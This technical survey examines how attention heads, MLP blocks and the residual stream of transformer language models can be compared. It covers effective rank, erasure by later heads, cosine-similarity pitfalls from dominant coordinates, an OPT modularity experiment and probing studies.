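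Random weights would produce some of this effect. A large square matrix of independent random numbers has very uneven gains, so if its inputs vary equally in all directions, its outputs have an effective rank of about 80%. The same calculation gives about 96% for a random matrix with the shape of the MLP's output matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, which has more even gains because it has 14,336 inputs for 4,096 outputs. This baseline is rough because real inputs do not vary equally in all directions, but it suggests that about half of the 30-point gap between attention and MLP outputs could come from the shapes of the matrices rather than from training.

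Some models may be limited more by how well attention heads choose where to attend than by how many dimensions the heads have for their output. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compares models with 0.6 billion parameters that differ in the width of the heads in the layers that attend to the whole context. With sixteen heads and 128 dimensions each for queries, keys and values, models scored 31.3 out of 100 on retrieval from long texts. Using eight heads with 512-dimensional values doubled the total number of output dimensions, but the score was still 31.3. With eight heads, 512-dimensional queries and keys, and 128-dimensional values, the score was 37.8. Results varied by several points between training runs, so this is weak evidence.

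### Single heads in vision models

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, studied the outputs of single heads, but only in vision transformers. They ran 80,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP, ViT and DINOv2. The direction of greatest variation accounted for about 50% of the variance in a head's output in early layers and about 10% in late layers.

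The number of directions needed to capture 99% of a head's variance rose steadily with depth. A second estimate of dimension, which uses distances between neighbouring points and works on curved surfaces, rose in the first half of the network and then fell. Points on a circle, for example, occupy a two-dimensional plane, but one number is enough to locate each of them. Heads in late layers appear to encode a few variables along curved surfaces that extend into many directions. Counting linear dimensions therefore measures how much space a head's output takes up, but can overstate how many variables it encodes.

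Some heads also had roles that depended largely on one direction. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP, Basile and colleagues chose one set of text descriptions to match its whole output and another to match only its direction of greatest variation. The two sets were nearly the same for some heads and clearly different for others. The main directions of specialised heads also stayed similar across image datasets. The heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B seem to use almost all their available dimensions, and none of these results show that heads in language models write to only a few.

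### Why the rank of a write differs from its effect on the stream

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found that at one layer the MLP block concentrates the residual stream into fewer dimensions, even though MLP outputs have a higher rank than attention outputs. The study computes effective rank from the covariance between token positions in a single prompt. Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the stream's effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the model and then rose again.

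Eliasof recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP at the layer with the minimum, using Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks. On average, attention raised the stream's effective rank by 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

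The two studies use different measures. Eliasof bases the shares on variances rather than singular values, and one prompt contains far fewer vectors than the 10 million used for Llama-3.1-8B. But the results would be compatible even if the measures were identical, because the effect of adding an output to the residual stream depends on what the stream already contains.

A low-rank write can raise the stream's effective rank by making its variation more even. For example, a stream with independent variances of 9 and 1 along two orthogonal directions has an effective rank of about 1.4, calculated from variance shares. If an attention block writes only along the weaker direction, adding independent variation with a variance of 8, its output has rank 1, but the stream's variances become 9 and 9 and its effective rank rises to 2.

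Now suppose an MLP block writes along both directions with a standard deviation of 2 in each. Along the first, its output rises and falls with the stream, which increases the stream's standard deviation from 3 to 5. Along the second, its output moves opposite to the stream, which reduces the standard deviation from 3 to 1. The MLP output has the maximum effective rank of 2, but the stream now has variances of 25 and 1, so its effective rank is about 1.2.

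Eliasof does not show that real MLP blocks lower the rank in this way. The measurements also cover only the layer where the stream's rank is lowest, on multiple-choice prompts, so they don't establish that attention always expands the stream or that MLPs always compress it.

### Later heads can erase an earlier write

Components do sometimes write against what is already in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream. To track whether a head's output $b$ was still present in a later stream vector $a$, they used the projection ratio:

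$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the stream contains all of $b$ and 0 when nothing remains along $b$'s direction. On 300 samples of training data, the ratio for the output of head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It dropped to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output, and together they removed about 91% of it in the median case. To test whether they were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from what the six heads read through their value matrices, but left it in the stream. The ratio after layer 2's attention block was then 0.91, meaning most of head 0.2's output remained. The heads were therefore mostly removing something they had read, rather than writing a fixed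 vector that happened to point the other way.

Such erasure supports the "memory management" suggestion in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". But Janiak and colleagues did not test whether later components reuse the freed space, and they stress that they studied one head in one small model.

Erasure also makes it harder to measure what a head contributes to a prediction. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the output favours. By this measure, head 0.2 appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about something being on the top or bottom of a cupboard. But its apparent contribution stayed the same when the head received unrelated text instead. Across samples of training data, the six erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent effect on the choice between the model's two leading predictions.

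### A smaller subspace is not a separate one

Attention and MLP blocks could write to separate subspaces if both used few enough dimensions. The toy addition model in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* may come close to this, since its MLP reads from almost exactly the subspace attention writes to but seems to write largely in other directions. However, only 11 of 128 dimensions are kept for each matrix, which leaves plenty of room for separation.

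Llama-3.1-8B has much less room for attention and the MLP to use separate subspaces. In layer 15, the subspace that recovers 99% of the loss for attention has 39.1% of the stream's dimensions, and the MLP's has 95.3%. These add up to 134.4%, so the two subspaces must share at least 34.4% of the stream's dimensions, or 88% of the dimensions in attention's subspace.

This calculation does not show how strongly the MLP writes in the shared directions. It might put most of its variation elsewhere, which would be a weaker kind of specialisation. Measuring the share of the MLP output's variance that falls within attention's 1,600 or so strongest directions would test this. If the MLP favoured no part of the stream, the share would be about 39%, and a much lower figure would mean it mostly avoids the directions attention uses. The effective ranks of the two outputs cannot settle this, because they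 don't identify which directions each block uses.

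## Comparing activations across kinds of text in OPT models

A researcher can test whether a block writes in different directions for code and news by running the model on both and comparing the block's output vectors. Pochinkov (2022), in *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, tried this with ten short texts and two models, and found no strong evidence for or against separate modules. This informal experiment prompted a clear statement of the argument that different subspaces imply different components.

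### The models and the texts

Pochinkov hoped to find parts of a language model that each do a distinct job. In an ideal demonstration, removing everything except the part that writes code would make the model continue a passage of Shakespeare with code.

The first attempt to find bottlenecks in OPT-125M used the Jacobian of a single block, the matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. With two tokens of input, the first MLP block's Jacobian had about 1,240 nonzero singular values out of a possible 1,536 (about 620 directions per token), while the attention block's showed no clear cut-off. With 34 tokens, the MLP block's Jacobian had about 9,200 out of 26,112 (about 270 directions per token). The likely reason is that OPT's MLP neurons output zero unless their input is positive, and a block can't respond to small changes in more directions than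 it has active neurons. But different tokens can activate different neurons, so the block may use a larger subspace across all tokens than it does for any one of them.

The main experiment compared activations in OPT-125M, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, and OPT-2.7B. Both belong to a family of models that Meta trained, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and described by Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) in *OPT*. The post gives OPT-2.7B 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 2,048, but the width is wrong. Zhang and colleagues list 2,560 for this model and 2,048 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. *μ-MoE* (2025) also gives 2,560, or 80 dimensions per head, for the copy on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site from which the post took its models. The parameter count is also consistent with 2,560. A transformer of this design with $L$ layers and width $d$ has about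 $12Ld^2$ parameters outside its embeddings, which makes 2.5 billion for a width of 2,560 but only 1.6 billion for 2,048. The error doesn't affect the results, because the comparison uses the vectors at whatever width the model produces.

OPT's training data is a bigger concern. It included a large collection of news stories, but Zhang and colleagues used only some parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, and left out its GitHub code and research papers. The models would have seen code and papers mainly in web pages and forum posts, so they are an unpromising place to look for a module that handles code.

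Pochinkov used four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three snippets of code (two from the Linux kernel and one from the web framework Angular), and cut each text to 512 tokens. At every layer, Pochinkov saved the attention block's output before it was added to the residual stream, and the decoder block's output, which is the residual stream after the MLP block has added its output. Pochinkov didn't save the MLP block's own output, so the results can't show whether attention and MLP blocks differ.

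At first the experiment compared only the last token of each text. Two unrelated texts might happen to have the same word there, so it then used ten positions per text, taking every fourth token from position 475 to position 511. This gives 100 vectors per layer and 4,950 pairs. The score for each pair was the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

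which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. The plots displayed negative scores as 0.

### How similarity changed with depth

In both models, attention outputs were alike in the first layers, differed most in the middle and became more alike again towards the end.

| Layers | Attention output, OPT-125M | Attention output, OPT-2.7B | Decoder output, both models |
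|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Most vectors very similar | Most vectors very similar, then only those from the same category | Moderate to high similarity overall |
| Middle | Mostly dissimilar, with faint category patterns | Hardly any similarity, even within one text | Similarity between categories slowly falls |
| Late | Some categories stand out; in the last layer all vectors become more similar, especially within a text or category | Similarity returns within each text, then more widely; at the end most vectors are similar, with slight traces of category | Similarity within categories emerges |

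The machine-learning papers had similar activations, but the Vox articles showed little similarity. In OPT-125M, the other group that stood out was the Linux code, which consisted of two snippets from one project. They may have looked alike because they shared a programming language and the project's names and conventions, rather than because both were code. Pochinkov thought the similarity depended more on the knowledge a text requires than on its style, but noted that simpler mechanisms such as induction heads could explain it. In that case, texts that repeat the same technical terms would produce similar outputs even if the model had no module for their subject.

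The 4,950 pairs are also much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only ten texts. Of the 45 pairs of different texts, 12 share a category and 33 do not. The post presents plots without averages or significance tests, but ten texts are enough for a simple test. There are 2,100 ways to divide them into groups of four, three and three, and one could count how many produce a gap between same-group and different-group similarity at least as large as the gap for the real categories. A small count would make chance an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still arise because two of the snippets come from the same project.

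Pochinkov also plotted single coordinates of the stream across layers. Most coordinates in OPT-125M looked random or showed only a hint of the categories, while coordinate 13 in OPT-2.7B separated the texts clearly. If the ten texts' average values fall in random order, the probability that every category forms an unbroken group is 1 in 700, so about four of OPT-2.7B's 2,560 coordinates should sort the texts perfectly by chance. The separation lasted over many layers, but this adds little evidence because the residual stream carries its values forward from one layer to the next.

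### Do separate subspaces imply separate components?

Lucius Bushnaq, who was working on modularity in neural networks, asked in a comment on the post whether the idea was that each component acts only on particular subspaces of the residual stream. If texts on different topics end up in different subspaces, different heads and MLPs would then have to be processing them, so different parts of the network would be active for different topics. Pochinkov replied that this was the main idea.

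A two-dimensional stream is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one head writes (5, 0) on code and (0, 5) on news. The two outputs are orthogonal, with a cosine of 0, even though the same head produced both and was equally active each time. A head in OPT-125M can write in up to 64 dimensions, so its outputs could be orthogonal across many categories of text.

A cosine of 1 between two categories also doesn't show that the same heads handle both. If head A writes (5, 0) on code and nothing on news, while head B writes (5, 0) on news and nothing on code, the attention block's output is (5, 0) for both categories and the cosine is 1.

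The argument depends on a further premise, that each component's write subspace lies entirely inside one category's subspace. A component would then have to leave its own subspace to write anything for another category. But an MLP block can write in almost any direction, and in GPT-2 small the heads within a layer overlap more than expected by chance. The premise also assumes most of what the experiment was meant to discover.

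The argument also has a gap at its start, because a cosine compares two vectors, not two subspaces. If the outputs for code alternate between (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the outputs for news do the same, half of the pairs from different categories will have a cosine of 0, even though both categories span the same plane.

Bushnaq proposed a more direct test that records which attention heads and MLP layers have notably high or low activations on different topics. He compared it to watching a brain in an MRI scanner as it reacts to pictures or sounds. The test gives the right answer in both examples above, because the single head is active on both categories while heads A and B switch on and off. Bushnaq suggested it only for modules that specialise by topic, and it would not find modules that carry out successive steps on every kind of text.

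Later work applied the idea to smaller units. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) identifies groups of neurons associated with particular functions and finds that disturbing a group's activations significantly affects its function. In *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov later pruned parts of models to test whether coding ability could be separated from other abilities.

### Single heads in OPT-125M

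In reply to Bushnaq, Pochinkov reported a first look at single heads in OPT-125M. Single heads did not seem clearly better than whole attention blocks at separating the categories. The main differences came from one coordinate with a very large value, rather than from heads becoming active on particular categories. Apart from an occasional large coordinate near the beginning and end of the network, heads in the same layer had outputs of similar size, and these were very small in most middle layers.

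This is weak evidence against specialised heads. The reply includes plots for only two of the 144 heads, both in the last layer, and gives no figures for how well any head separates the categories. It also describes the 64 numbers inside each head before the output matrix maps them into the residual stream, so a large value there doesn't correspond to a large coordinate of the stream. Pochinkov suspected that more interesting differences might be in the queries and keys.

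A large coordinate could come from a constant in the head's weights. OPT adds a fixed vector $b_V$, called a bias, to every value vector. Because attention weights sum to one, the bias passes through the weighted average unchanged:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j + b_V$$

The head therefore adds the same vector at every token of every text. If one entry of $b_V$ is large, that coordinate will be large for code, papers and news, and will raise the similarity between their activations.

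Attention sinks could have the same effect. These tokens, often the first in the text, receive a large share of a head's attention whatever the text is about. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that sink tokens with extreme activations become nearly identical vectors after normalisation. A head that attends mostly to such a token will write almost the same output for any text. No measurements on OPT-125M support either explanation, but one could test both by subtracting the bias and recording how much attention goes to the first token.

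### How a large shared coordinate distorts cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors from the origin, but the vectors in a language model often cluster some distance from it. If a code text has the vector (10, 1, 0) and a news text has (10, 0, 1), their dot product is 100 and each has a length of $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. This score mostly reflects the large coordinate that the texts share. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves only how they differ, (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1.

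The score of −1 also needs careful interpretation, because subtracting the mean of any two different vectors from each of them makes them exact opposites. More generally, if $n$ vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, so ten unrelated texts would average about −0.11. It is safer to estimate the mean from a large, separate sample of text, with the categories balanced so that the mean doesn't lie closer to one of them.

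*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this offset in GPT-2 by averaging the vectors of each token type (each entry in the model's vocabulary). In the early and middle layers, a typical token type's average was about 0.8 times as far from the centre of the cluster as the centre was from the origin. In the last layer, the ratio was 0.3. If token types differ from the centre in unrelated directions, the averages of any two will have a cosine of roughly $1/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is this ratio. Even unrelated words would then have a cosine of about 0.61 in the early and middle layers and 0.92 in the last layer.

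Centring can remove nearly all of this background similarity. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) clusters activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M and reports that the average cosine similarity between the cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centring.

### Dominant dimensions

The shared part is often concentrated in very few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations have 768 coordinates. They split cosine similarity into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, and averaged each term over random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it.

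These coordinates also largely determined which pairs looked similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three coordinates from GPT-2's final layer, cosines over the other 765 explained only 23% of the variation in the original scores. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero hardly changed GPT-2's predictions. Many of these coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. Two tokens in the OPT experiment could likewise have looked similar because both were punctuation, whatever the texts were about.

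Subtracting the mean isn't enough if the dominant coordinate also varies a lot. Suppose two code vectors are (12, 1, 0) and (8, 1, 0), and two news vectors are (12, 0, 1) and (8, 0, 1). Every raw cosine is above 0.98. After centring, the first code vector has a cosine of −0.78 with the other code vector and 0.78 with the first news vector, so it looks more like news than code because the large coordinate still dominates. Dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this. The code vectors become (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), with a cosine of 0.33, and the cosine between the first code vector and the first news vector becomes −0.33.

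Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in real models. They compared cosine similarities with human judgements of word similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary most. Standardisation, which centres the activations and then divides by the standard deviation, worked best overall.

The closest evidence on OPT comes from a larger model in the family. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates in the last layer whose typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all activations. OPT-13B had four, out of 5,120, and their values averaged 29 standard deviations above the mean magnitude. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%. If the smaller OPT models are similar, a few coordinates with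 little effect on predictions could account for much of the late rise in similarity, at least in the decoder outputs.

In other models, removing the dominant coordinates hurts performance. Pythia-12B had 36 of them, and removing them lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. Macocco and colleagues found that these coordinates mostly help the model predict very common words such as "the". Removing them may make it easier to compare topics, but it also discards information the model uses.

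*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, extreme values at very few tokens, from outlier features, coordinates with large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none shared a coordinate with the massive activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds extreme values mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Using positions 475 to 511 therefore avoids the first token, where the problem is worst, but does not avoid every extreme value.

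These outliers should affect decoder outputs more than attention outputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces massive activations to a few early MLP blocks, after which they persist in the residual stream. They therefore appear in later decoder outputs, but they can affect an attention block's output only through that block's input.

The problem is also much worse in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that the largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was around 8,000, while values in Llama-3-8B rose gradually to only 30 or 40. Where the middle layers had very large activations, one or two directions held 50 to 90% of the variance. This supports the suggestion that a few directions with very large activations explain the low effective rank of the residual stream in some Qwen models, although the evidence comes from a different Qwen model. Changing the architecture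 may not remove the extreme values either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their predictions, and the extreme values reappeared inside it.

### Scaled cosine similarity

Cosine similarity also discards length, so it treats an almost silent block and a very active one alike. To address this, Pochinkov added plots of what the post calls scaled cosine similarity. Instead of giving every vector a length of 1, it divides all of them by the length $M$ of the longest one:

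$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{M^2}$$

The patterns looked much the same as before, but the plots now showed that output size varied between texts. A vector's score with itself is its squared length divided by $M^2$, so the diagonal shows how active the block was on each token. This comes close to Bushnaq's proposal, though for a whole attention block rather than each head.

Off-diagonal scores are harder to interpret. Two identical vectors of length 0.1 have a cosine of 1, but if the longest vector has a length of 10, their scaled score is only 0.0001. Pochinkov pointed out that two outputs close to zero should count as very similar, since the block did almost nothing in either case. Scaling also doesn't remove a large shared coordinate. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have equal lengths, so they still score 0.99.

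Because $M$ is the same for every pair, the scaled score ranks pairs in the same order as the plain dot product. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, using datasets that label how closely pairs of sentences match. The dot product performed worst, and its correlation with the labels was on average 0.082 below that of cosine similarity.

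Length can still be useful for other purposes. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses changes in a model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Measures based on the size of the change worked much better than those based on cosine similarity for the Qwen3 reasoning models, though not always for models without reasoning training. For the OPT question, the clearest approach would be to report the length of each output separately and use a corrected similarity measure for direction.

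### Alternatives to raw cosine

Two quick checks show whether raw cosines are safe to interpret. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs, and the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert \text{mean of the vectors} \rVert}{\text{mean of their lengths}}$$

which is near 1 when all vectors share one dominant direction and near 0 when they spread evenly. A cosine of 0.7 between two papers means little if random pairs average 0.65.

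When the checks reveal a dominant direction, removing it often improves cosine comparisons. Nine of the encoders that Parupudi studied had much of their variance in a few directions. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in a single coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. Across the nine, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the correlation between cosine similarity and the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely changed the advantage that other measures had over cosine. In the ten encoders with more even variance, removing the top directions slightly lowered the correlation, by 0.014.

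Comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values raised the correlation by 0.053 in the nine affected encoders, without removing any coordinates. Ranking limits the influence of a very large coordinate because it can only take the top rank. These tests measured similarity of meaning using one vector per sentence, so they don't show which measure would best separate code from news in attention outputs.

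A larger version of the OPT experiment might be tempted to average all the tokens of each text to reduce noise. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this introduces a new error when texts differ in length. Averaging cancels what is particular to each token but keeps the mean that all tokens share, so longer texts look more alike. For unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

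$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the typical squared distance of a token's vector from the shared mean, divided by the squared length of that mean. With $\rho = 10$, two texts of 10 tokens would have a cosine of 0.5 and two texts of 100 tokens a cosine of 0.91. In four code models, the difference in token counts alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in how close other programming languages appeared to be to Python. The OPT experiment avoided this error by comparing single tokens from texts of equal length.

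Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. If $X$ and $Y$ are matrices with one row per token, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

In CodeLlama-7B, this cut by 83% the variation explained by text length and two other properties of the code, and reversed the apparent effect of length. However, the standard method centres each column first, whereas the version they describe is affected by a shift shared by all the vectors. A large shared mean can also push the score towards 1, which might partly explain why English and French sentences scored 0.9997 in Mistral-7B.

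CKA has two further drawbacks for comparing kinds of text. Every row of $X$ needs a matching row in $Y$, which works for a sentence and its translation but not for a news article and a piece of kernel code. Rotating all the vectors in $Y$ also leaves the score unchanged. Two heads that write the same information into orthogonal subspaces would therefore have a CKA of 1, so CKA cannot detect whether heads use distinct subspaces.

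Another commenter on the OPT post noticed that the similarity plots looked like a diagonal plus a low-rank pattern, and wondered what the low-rank part represented. A vector shared by all texts would contribute one dimension to this pattern. If each category also had its own typical vector, the three categories would add at most two dimensions after centring. The plots could therefore show clear blocks for papers and code even if the categories differed along only two of the stream's 768 or 2,560 dimensions.

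## Reading a category from heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream

The cosine comparisons in OPT measured overall similarity between outputs, which a few large coordinates can dominate. A read-out measures only how well one component's output predicts a known property, such as the language of a text or the religion of the person it describes. Researchers can compare scores for the same read-out across a head, an MLP block and the residual stream.

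### How a read-out works

Most read-outs are trained probes. One runs the model on labelled examples, saves a component's output vector for each, and fits a simple function from vectors to labels. If the rows of $X$ are the saved vectors and $Y$ holds the labels coded as zeros and ones, ridge regression gives the weights

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The score is the accuracy of the predictions $XW$ on examples left out of the fit. Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

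A probe can score well even on new examples by memorising words from its training data. *Model Internal Sleuthing* checks for this by assigning each word form a random label and training an identical probe on those labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones. In English, probes for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") had accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but selectivity near zero. Probes for inflection, such as tense or number, had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6.

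A successful probe on the residual stream also doesn't show where a property came from. The property may be readable at a layer merely because the stream still holds what much earlier layers wrote, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out. That study therefore looks for the layer where the average probe score rises most steeply, not just the one with the highest accuracy.

Probing a head's own output only partly solves this problem. A head's value matrix projects the stream onto 64 or 128 dimensions, and a property already in the stream will usually survive the projection. If a head in a 4,096-dimensional model reads 128 random dimensions, it keeps about 3% of the squared length of both the signal and everything else, so their ratio stays about the same. A probe should therefore be able to read a widely available property from most heads, whether or not they use it.

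### Why the best of many heads scores too high

A model has far more heads than layers, which makes it unfair to compare the best head with the best layer of the residual stream. Suppose no read-out contains any information, and each score is random noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 33 residual-stream read-outs will score about 0.21 on average, and the best of 1,024 heads about 0.32. (This assumes independent scores. Heads resemble one another, so their real advantage is smaller.)

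Held-out selection corrects for this by choosing the head on one set of data and scoring it on another, so that luck in the first set doesn't raise its score. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), for example, chooses the heads that attend most to certain letters in one set of conversations and measures them only in others. The best layer of the residual stream should be chosen and scored on separate data too, since that choice also involves some luck.

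### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied these corrections to 1,089 read-outs from Mistral-7B: 1,024 heads, 33 points in the residual stream and 32 MLP outputs. It tested whether distances between demographic groups inside the model match distances between those groups' real opinions. Each of the 169 groups is defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The groups fall into six attribute types, one for each pair of attributes.

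The real distances between groups came from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a survey of people in the United States. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how far one group's answers would have to shift along the answer scale to match the other's, and averaged this over up to 300 questions. For the model's distances, Robbani wrote four short descriptions of each group, saved the outputs at the last token, and took one minus the cosine similarity between the two groups' outputs. The score, which requires no trained probe, is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances within an attribute type.

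The table gives the best scores before and after correction. "New wording" means choosing the location using three descriptions and scoring it on the fourth. "New groups" means choosing it using half the groups and scoring it on the other half. The new-wording columns come from a more conservative procedure, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Attribute type | Best residual layer | Best head | Residual, new wording | Head, new wording | Head, new groups |
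|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The best heads scored higher than chance would produce. When Robbani shuffled the group labels and searched all 1,024 heads again, only 5% of trials gave a best score above a threshold that ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 depending on the type. With new wording, heads still scored higher than the residual stream in all six types, though Robbani counts only five as wins because the margin for education and income is very small.

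Testing with new wording removes luck that depends on phrasing. But the groups and survey distances stay the same, so a head that arranges 18 groups correctly by chance may well do so again. Testing on new groups is stricter. On that test, heads beat the best residual layer in three types and fall below it in the other three. The residual layer's score is not corrected for luck, which biases the comparison against heads, so the three wins are fairly secure. All three involve party affiliation, as one would expect if the best heads mostly separated Democrats from Republicans.

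One head, 11.16, scored between 0.33 and 0.67 in every type without being chosen separately for each. Some of this came from the group names, since groups with similar names often have similar opinions. After Robbani controlled for word similarity, the head's correlation stayed between 0.35 and 0.59 in five types, but for race and religion it fell to 0.23 and was no longer clearly significant. Heads also scored higher than the residual stream in Qwen3-8B-Base and two versions of it trained further to simulate people, where head 33.9 had a similar role.

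A typical head scores much lower. In every type, the average score over all the heads in any quarter of Mistral's layers was below that of the best residual layer. The information is spread across many heads. In the two strongest types, 84 to 92% of all heads scored above 0.3.

The MLP outputs scored about as well as the residual stream but worse than the best heads. However, each MLP read-out combines thousands of neurons, while each head read-out covers only one of the 32 heads in its layer. The study didn't score single MLP neurons or whole attention blocks, so it can't show whether attention holds more of this information than the MLPs do. It also recorded each head's 128 numbers before the output matrix was applied, so the head scores describe attention neurons rather than directions in the residual stream.

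### Dilution

Robbani attributes the gap to dilution, since the residual stream sums the outputs of all components and the others can mask a few informative heads. For example, suppose one head's output places group A at distance 1 from group B and 3 from group C, which matches their opinions. Other components write in orthogonal directions and separate A from B by 4 and A from C by 2. In the sum, the distances are $\sqrt{1+16} \approx 4.1$ and $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$, so A now seems closer to C.

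Robbani tested another explanation, that heads score higher because their vectors have fewer dimensions. A set of random 128-dimensional projections of the residual stream, equal in number to the heads, scored about the same as the stream and usually well below the heads. This rules out dimension as the main cause. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so they also preserve the dilution.

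A shared offset doesn't explain the gap either. Subtracting the mean from the stream vectors at layer 17 lowered the scores in all three types where Robbani tried it. But subtracting the mean doesn't remove coordinates that vary widely, and these can still dominate cosine distances, as they did in the last layers of GPT-2.

Dilution makes information harder to find with cosine distance but doesn't necessarily destroy it. In the example above, a trained probe could recover the original distances by measuring only along the head's directions. Much of the best heads' advantage in Mistral may therefore come from the use of an untrained score.

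### Comparisons with trained probes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) used trained probes in *HalluTracer* and found no such advantage for heads. They predicted whether statements were true from the activations of five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer they trained a probe on every head and kept the one with the highest training score, then averaged the predictions over layers. They also trained one residual-stream probe per layer and averaged those predictions in the same way. The two AUROCs differed by at most 0.005 on two benchmarks, and the residual stream's was about 0.02 higher on a third.

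The choice of heads hardly mattered. In three of the models, a random head from each layer scored only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points below the best one, and the worst head scored 0.5 to 3.7 points below it. The heads' predictions were also highly correlated, so the 28 or 32 heads in a layer gave only about four to six independent signals, measured by effective rank. The experiment shows that one can easily read the same property from nearly every head, though the property it tested, truthfulness, isn't a content category.

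The closest comparison by subject area is in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which trained the same kind of probe on residual, MLP and attention activations from Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 to detect harmful requests. It scored the probes with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. On chemistry, MLP activations scored highest in all three models, 6.6 to 12 points above the residual stream. On biology, attention activations scored highest in Llama and Gemma, 1.5 and 2.4 points above the residual stream, while MLP activations scored highest in Qwen.

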